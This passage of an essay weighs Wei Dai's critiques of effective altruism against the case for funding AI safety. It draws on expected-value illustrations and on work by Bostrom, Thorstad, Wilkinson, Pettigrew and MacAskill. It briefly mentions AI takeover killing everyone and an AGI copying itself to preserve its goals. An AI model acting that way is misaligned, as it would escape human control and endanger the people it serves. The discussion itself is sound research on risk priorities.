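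Dai's idea was to leave any escape attempt to a superintelligence descended from us, which would first work out whether trying was wise, then use some of our universe's resources to search for larger ones. Mistakes would be easy to make and experiments couldn't correct them, so Dai emphasised improving our civilisation's ability to reason about philosophy. When asked whether this was a form of Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts money by promising an absurdly large reward, Dai wasn't sure. Dai thought the analogy was loose and noted that the essay recommends getting into a position to answer the question, which is very different from paying the mugger.

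A commenter also doubted that larger universes should matter so much more than ours. If there is a 10 percent chance that both matter equally, one way of averaging makes the larger ones matter at most ten times as much as ours. The other way could give almost any number, as with Anna's two prices.

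## What follows for giving priority to AI risk

*Questioning the Foundations of EA* draws no conclusion about AI, and what its two arguments imply for AI risk depends on why someone cares about that risk. One reason is that advanced AI might kill the people now alive. Another is that extinction would also prevent all the lives that could come later. Both reasons support much of the same work, but Dai's arguments affect them differently.

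### Present lives and future lives

Suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. Nobody knows the real figure, and this one is only an illustration. With eight billion people alive, the money would save, in expectation,

8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 800,000 lives,

at $1,250 each. That is a quarter of the $5,000 that Scott Alexander cites as the price of saving a life through charity.

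If survival also let 10¹⁶ future people live, far fewer than Bostrom's estimates allow, the same money would secure about 10¹² lives in expectation, at a tenth of a cent each.

On these numbers, AI safety ranks above malaria nets even if future people are given no moral weight. William MacAskill makes a related point in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert. He expects AI to change society so fast that anyone with ordinary concern for future generations has reason to prepare, whether or not they accept longtermism.

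Dividing concern among strangers doesn't change which cause takes priority. Anna, whose two prices for a stranger were $10,000 and $0.000005, would value $1 billion spent on each cause as follows.

| | Malaria nets | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Present lives saved | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Value if she multiplies | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Value if she divides | $1 | $4 |

If she divides, AI safety is still four times as good as the other cause, but neither is worth anywhere near $1 billion to her. The ranking holds only if she counts all strangers equally. If she cares less about future people than present ones, the advantage AI safety gets from counting future people shrinks.

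Anna also has reason to fund the project for her friends' sake. She would pay $500,000 to save a close friend, so cutting that friend's risk of death by one in 10,000 is worth $50 to her, much more than the $4 she would give to reduce the risk for everyone else. If all eight billion people shared the cost of the project equally, each would pay 12.5 cents. People who cared only about their families and friends could therefore have good reason to fund it together, although each would be tempted to let the others pay.

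The bargaining argument, by contrast, removes the utilitarian side's influence over our universe, unless decisions here can affect larger ones, but leaves every other reason for saving present people. In the illustration, the benefit falls from 10¹² lives to 800,000. AI safety still saves more lives per dollar than malaria nets, but by a factor of four instead of five million. If $1 billion lowered the risk by one in 100,000 instead, saving a present life would cost $12,500 and malaria nets would be more cost-effective, although saving a life would still cost only a cent if future people were included.

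### Can money reduce the risk?

The present-lives case therefore needs better evidence than the far-future case. It must show that a project would reduce the risk as well as that AI is dangerous, because a risk can be high without anyone knowing how to lower it. Researchers can test malaria nets by comparing villages with and without them, but they can't run a trial on human extinction. Safety work can also backfire, for example if an ineffective method makes developers confident enough to release a dangerous system. Counting future people doesn't solve that problem, because it multiplies the estimated harms and benefits by the same factor.

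A concern for present people may also favour building advanced AI sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could extend this to about 1,400 years by curing ageing. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy rises whenever

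(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow. His 2003 case for accepting a delay of millions of years depended on counting future people. So if Dai's bargain removes the far future from consideration, it could greatly change how long we should wait.

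It would not make safety work less valuable. On Bostrom's assumptions, lowering the risk at launch by one in 10,000 adds about 51 days to each person's life expectancy, compared with a day and a half if survivors had only 40 years left.

Bostrom said in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he doesn't endorse the present-people view as a complete account of ethics, but thinks it may deserve a caucus in the moral parliament. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

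### How much is the future worth?

Both of Dai's arguments assume that the far future could contain enormous value. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward*, without rejecting total utilitarianism or expected value. He points out that people who think extinction is likely this century often think preventing it is astronomically valuable, and argues that the first belief undermines the second.

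In his simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20 percent, that is only 5*v*, because humanity probably won't last much longer. Halving this century's risk, from 20 to 10 percent, is then worth 0.1 × 5*v* = 0.5*v*. If the risk were 2 percent, surviving would be worth 50*v*, and halving this century's risk would be worth 0.01 × 50*v*, also 0.5*v*. The results are equal because when the risk is ten times higher, halving it reduces it by ten times as much, but surviving is worth a tenth as much.

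In this model, if the risk is 20 percent and a century contains ten billion lives, the $1 billion project saves about five million lives in expectation instead of a trillion. Five million is only about six times the benefit to people now alive.

The far-future case becomes much stronger if the danger is temporary. Thorstad considers a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent. If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent per century, the project is worth 16*v*. If it lasts 50 centuries, the project is worth only 0.1*v*. He compares these cases to facing a 20 percent daily chance of death for a weekend or for a year. Someone facing it for a weekend should try hard to survive, but someone facing it for a year might do better to enjoy the time they have.

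Thorstad doubts that humanity will become safe soon enough by growing wiser or richer or by settling other planets. But he sets aside the possibility that AI will make it safe, for instance by helping a single authority manage every other risk. This is a large gap in his argument when it is applied to AI, because many people who worry about AI expect the arrival of superintelligence to be the main danger and a well-behaved superintelligence to prevent later ones. He also accepts that some safety projects may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today.

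Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), raises a more basic problem, which is that the expected value of the future may not exist. His example is the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the outcome has value 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is odd and −2ⁿ/*n* when it is even. Multiplying each value by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

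The sum of the terms in this order approaches 0.69. Taking two positive terms for every negative one gives 1.04, and other orders can give any total. No order is the correct one, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson thinks we may be able to rule out anyone ever playing this game. His stronger argument is that the same problem plausibly arises from the probabilities we should give to different amounts of value after our specific predictions run out, when we have almost no evidence about what will happen. If so, an impartial person who adds up value and uses ordinary expected value theory could never call one option better than another.

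This wouldn't favour malaria nets over AI safety, because saving a child also affects the distant future. Wilkinson doesn't want to abandon the comparison either. Several existing extensions of expected value theory fail to repair it, but he describes a stronger one that may succeed. Dai's bargain has a different problem, since Tom and Eve can compare their options and disagree only about which universe matters more to them.

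### Futures that go badly

Preventing extinction also makes terrible futures possible. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, compares a billion years of great happiness with a billion years of equally great misery. In his model, the probability of the happy future is one in 100,000, and the probability of the miserable one is one in ten million. Reducing extinction risk raises both probabilities by the same proportion, so the gain in expected happiness is 100 times the gain in expected misery.

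Expected value theory therefore strongly favours preventing extinction. But many people would take 30 extra years of good life for certain over a 50 percent chance of 100 years, even though the gamble's expected value is 50 years. Pettigrew argues that it can be reasonable to apply the same caution to moral decisions, by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. In his model, the ranking reverses once the miserable future gets more than about 100 times as much extra weight as the happy one, so a sufficiently cautious utilitarian should prefer a peaceful end to humanity.

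Pettigrew leaves open whether this discredits caution or the utilitarian view of value that he combines with it. The conclusion also assumes that we can't make the miserable future less likely without doing the same to the happy one. Someone who fears the miserable future could try to make it less likely if humanity survives, for example by preventing a dictator from using AI to stay in power forever. Caution would then change which AI risks come first, but it wouldn't make the far future less important. The bargaining argument would also reduce the influence of concern about the miserable future, because it applies to distant misery as well as distant happiness.

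*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, argues against Bostrom's rule that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. That rule makes sense if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Otherwise, making a surviving civilisation somewhat better could matter as much as helping it survive.

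In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. A strong world government would remove the danger but permanently make the future 5 percent worse by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If a good future is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, while accepting it gives 95. Following Bostrom's rule would mean accepting the government anyway.

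One defence of the rule is that any civilisation that survives will eventually discover what is good and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi answer that a dictator might discover what is good and not care. They add that different groups might divide up space and use their shares very differently, which would leave the future anywhere between worthless and excellent. They think this century could settle such matters permanently, because AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely and copy itself to preserve its goals.

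They propose working on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. Besides extinction, this could include the rights of digital minds, the ownership of space, and who holds power when AGI arrives. Dai's bargain would weaken the case for parts of this agenda more than the case for work on AI takeover. A takeover could kill everyone alive, while a bad division of distant galaxies might never affect them.

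### Dai's own priorities

Dai's recent writing treats AI as extremely important without relying on Singer's moral argument. In an October 2025 comment on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that links back to the 2022 post, Dai wrote, "I don't call myself an EA", citing scepticism about Singer-style impartial altruism. Dai was wary of making EA the centre of work on the transition to advanced AI, since this might suggest that only unusually altruistic people have reason to care about it. Dai also thought EA attracts people who are too certain that a specific kind of altruism is right, which could be a problem in a field that needs good philosophical judgement. MacAskill replied that EA shouldn't be the only centre, but that almost nobody else was doing the work.

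A day earlier, Dai had argued in a comment on the same post that solving some AI problems probably requires pausing AI development for decades. For example, protecting the welfare of AI systems may require understanding consciousness, and defending people against AI persuasion may require understanding how philosophy makes progress. Dai worried that people who built careers on quicker solutions would later resist a pause.

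MacAskill favours slowing down too, but expects shorter pauses to provide much of the benefit. He thinks extending a pause from six months to a year would help at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to achieve. Dai answered that a good future may require solving several problems at once, and gave a formula to show how this changes the value of time. Suppose that after *x* years the chance of solving any one problem is

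*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10).

The chance of solving one problem rises from 50 percent to 75 percent after ten years and 87.5 percent after twenty. The chance of solving four independent problems is *f*(*x*)⁴, which rises from 6 percent to 32 percent and then 59 percent, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first. Extending the pause from six months to a year adds only about one percentage point. The formula is only an example, but it shows how one long pause could be worth much more than several short ones. Dai also wrote there of losing "most of the potential value of the universe", so Dai evidently still cares about the far future despite the 2014 essay.

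In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Dai argued that work on highly legible safety problems may do little good or even cause harm. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI's release until someone solves it. Solving such a problem can bring the release forward, leaving less time for problems that those leaders don't recognise. Dai also concluded that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

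Several commenters on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that leaders would wait. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release their systems regardless, solving a legible problem makes those systems safer without hastening their release. Dai also discussed a counterargument attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may need to solve legible problems in today's models before they can tackle obscure ones in later models. Dai replied that there might be even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

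When commenters asked for examples, Dai responded with a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety seriously, and the need for AIs to be good at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. In December 2025 another Forum user asked what Dai would have AIs work on if there were $1 billion to spend on their labour and no prospect of a pause. Dai had come to think good strategic advice might matter even more than good philosophy, because humans are so bad at strategy. Dai would start by asking an AI, if it were competent and trustworthy enough, what else to do with the money.
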